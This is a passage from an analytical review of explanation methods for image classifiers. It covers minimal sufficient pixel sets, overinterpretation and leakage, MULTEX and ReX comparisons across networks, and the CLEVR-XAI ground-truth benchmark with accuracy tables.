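Carter and colleagues conclude that the explanations are faithful and the classifiers are at fault, because they find strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They call this overinterpretation. If they are right, an explanation that highlighted the object would hide the problem. Alternatively, the search may have found patterns that the network happens to react to when most of an image is missing, but that play little part in how it classifies complete photographs.

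The main argument for a defect is the retraining experiment. If the selected pixels only exploited one network's quirks, a new network should not be able to learn the classes from them. Yet the new CIFAR-10 networks were about as accurate as those trained on complete images. The same was true when one architecture chose the pixels and another learned from them:

| Network that chose the pixels | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
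|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

A network's accuracy on a small set of pixels depends almost entirely on which network chose them. ResNet20 is more accurate on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 chose (94.88%) than on complete images (92.52%). This suggests that the choice of pixels reveals ResNet18's prediction. Carter and colleagues instead take the accuracy as proof that the pixels carry real statistical signals.

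Suppose every photograph contains blue and yellow pixels, and the search keeps the blue ones when the first network predicts "boat" and the yellow ones when it predicts "duck". A new network trained on the kept pixels can then learn the prediction from their colour, although colour would be useless in the complete photographs. The choice of pixels leaks the prediction, much like the leak Rong and colleagues found in the shape of ROAR's masks. To measure this leak, one could run the search for a randomly assigned class in each image and check whether a new network can learn that class from the kept pixels.

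Choosing pixels at random can't leak a model's prediction. Networks trained on random pixels still did far better than guessing, as in the ROAR study, so sparse pixels contain plenty of real evidence. On CIFAR-10, however, these networks were much less accurate than networks trained on pixels selected to keep the prediction, and leaked predictions may account for much of the difference.

Other results in the paper suggest an artefact. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues attribute this to each network relying on different signals, which is possible, but we would also expect these results if the search had exploited each network's own responses to masked images.

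The location of the pixels also depends on how the search is run. For ResNet20, the pixels clustered along the bottom border of the image, but they moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random. The gradient version of the search put them near the edges on CIFAR-10. Carter and colleagues reply that every sufficient set reaches the threshold, whichever search found it. This is true, but this instability weakens their claim that ImageNet classifiers depend heavily on backgrounds, because their evidence is a concentration of pixels near the borders, found with the same gradient version.

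The size of the sets is better evidence of a defect. Misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones at every threshold, even though the networks were less confident about them, which should have made the sets larger. So set size seems related to mistakes on complete images. Training with a random 20% of the pixels missing enlarged the sets and raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 5 to 6 percentage points. This result fits both views, since such training may discourage reliance on meaningless patterns and also makes missing pixels more familiar.

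Sparse patterns can easily produce confident predictions. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) starts from a blank canvas and greedily changes up to 2% of its pixels, which steadily raises a vision transformer's confidence that the image shows a peacock. Carter and colleagues' search has less freedom because it can't introduce new colours, but it still has a huge number of possible pixel sets to choose from.

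Some small sets do mean something to people. In an example from *EXP-CAM* (2025), about 2% of the pixels keep the label "otter" with high confidence, and they lie mainly on the animal's face and fur.

On balance, the CIFAR-10 results show that these networks make high-confidence predictions from patterns that people can't read. This is a defect in itself, but it doesn't show that the networks use those patterns to classify complete images.

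### Many different sets can be enough

An image may have several sufficient sets with no pixels in common. The 2018 method looks for them by masking each set it finds and searching again, until the classifier's score on the remaining pixels falls below the threshold. If a classifier outputs the larger of two scores, each computed from a separate part of the image, and both scores are above the threshold, the method returns both parts.

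An image can have a very large number of minimal sufficient pixel sets. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green. If the image is entirely green, any half of its pixels is a minimal sufficient set. A 4-pixel image therefore has 6 such sets, and a 10-pixel image has 252.

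Their program, MULTEX, moves a circular window over the image until the pixels inside it are enough to produce the original label, then removes any that aren't necessary. On 3,923 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, it found at least two non-overlapping sets in 1,871 images when each set had to keep 90% of the original confidence, and in 3,590 when each set only had to keep the top label. In a photograph of a tennis player labelled "racket", two of the sets included part of the racket and gave a confidence of about 0.23. A third showed part of the player's shorts and gave 0.25.

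Two heatmaps may therefore mark entirely different pixels and have equally low distortion. Comparing their distortion doesn't show which of those pixels the classifier used, and it may have used both sets. The set with the lowest distortion may also be the least sensible one, as in the shorts example.

Showing people several of these sets may help them understand the classifier. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided images into 49 patches and searched for combinations that kept 90% of the confidence. The search found a combination of 10 or fewer patches for about 80% of ImageNet images, while choosing patches by Grad-CAM's ranking did so for only about 50%. They then showed people a diagram of several such combinations and how the confidence fell when a patch was missing. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021),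 the diagram raised people's accuracy in predicting the network's response to partly covered images from 57% to 86%, while single heatmaps gave no significant improvement.

Another option is to require a pixel set that is both sufficient and necessary, which *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls a complete explanation. If a picture shows two dogs and either one is enough for the label, such a set must include pixels from both.

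### Different classifiers, different sets

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compares minimal sufficient pixel sets across 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. It uses a program called ReX, which hides blocks of the image, divides the important blocks into smaller ones and ranks the pixels. ReX then restores pixels in that order, setting all others to zero, until the original top label returns. The table gives the range over three classifiers of each type. The accuracy is for the 500 images with known labels.

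| Type of classifier | Average set, % of image | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | 5.0–8.1 | 88.0–89.4 |
| EVA (very large vision transformers) | 5.4–7.0 | 89.0–89.4 |
| ViT (other vision transformers) | 9.9–15.6 | 87.2–90.0 |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4 | 82.8–84.2 |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0 | 80.0–84.0 |

The sets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of both sets, so 1 means identical sets. Between the best classifiers of each type, the coefficient averaged 0.14 to 0.30. Differences in set size explain part of this low overlap. Even if EVA Giant's set always lay entirely inside Inception's, their coefficient would be only about 0.38, but the measured value was 0.14.

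Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. They also note that a classifier can have a small set only if it works well on zeroed images, so set size partly measures robustness to zeroing. The same method could therefore look much better at 10% of the pixels when tested on EVA than when tested on Inception.

In this study, misclassified images had larger sets than correctly classified ones, by 2.6% of the image area, whereas Carter and colleagues found that they had smaller sets. The two studies used different classifiers and different definitions of sufficiency, so neither result should be treated as general.

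Inception v3, which both studies tested, needed 23.9% of the image on average according to Kelly and colleagues, but only 9.1% according to Carter and colleagues, who set the stricter condition of 90% confidence. Carter and colleagues included only images that the network already recognised with that confidence, which may explain some of the gap. The search methods probably explain the rest, because ReX builds its ranking from blocks while backward selection can pick scattered pixels. *MiSS* (2026), which finds minimal sufficient sets for three-dimensional point clouds, accordingly limits its guarantee to a given division of the input, type of alteration and threshold.

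### Tests with a known answer region

CLEVR-XAI, a question-answering benchmark, tests heatmaps without measuring distortion. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes its 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A program generated both the scene and the question, so it can also identify the sphere's pixels, which form the answer region. There are 39,761 questions about a single object. Another 100,000 involve comparisons, counting or positions, and for these the region contains the objects the program had to find to reach the answer.

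Two scores measure how well a heatmap agrees with the region. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total relevance that lies inside the region. Rank accuracy is the share of the heatmap's top K pixels that lie inside it, where K is the number of pixels in the region. If the region has 400 pixels and contains 300 of the heatmap's top 400, rank accuracy is 0.75.

Arras and colleagues compared eleven methods, counting Excitation Backprop, a special case of LRP, separately. The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly. These are some of the results for its correct answers:

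| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

LRP also came first on the complex questions when the region contained only the objects that a question singles out. These results contradict ROAR, in which Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than a random order. Arras and colleagues trust their test more because it uses the original network and unaltered images, which avoids the off-distribution problem.

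Each method's settings were chosen by its score on the same single-object questions, which probably inflates the scores of methods with many settings. Integrated Gradients would have scored only 0.27 with a black baseline instead of the average colour. Samek is also one of LRP's developers.

Agreement with the region is also an imperfect standard because the region leaves out shadows, which could reveal an object's shape, and other objects, which a network may look at to make sure it has found the right one. A correct heatmap that highlights these would score lower. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which only the object can answer. LRP's mass accuracy was almost the same, at 0.87, so shadows probably matter little.

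Rank accuracy can also penalize a sparse explanation. If the network relies on 50 pixels of an object that covers 1,000, a perfect heatmap gives relevance to those 50 and zero to everything else. Its mass accuracy is 1, but the other 950 of its top 1,000 pixels are tied at zero, so its rank accuracy could be close to 0. A heatmap that spreads its relevance evenly over the object scores 1 on both measures without showing which pixels mattered.

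Running backward selection on the CLEVR network, where the relevant regions are known, could still help settle the dispute over small pixel sets by showing where the sufficient pixels lie. The grey background contains no evidence except shadows and the outlines of objects. If a few background pixels away from both were enough to preserve the answer, the search would have found an artefact.
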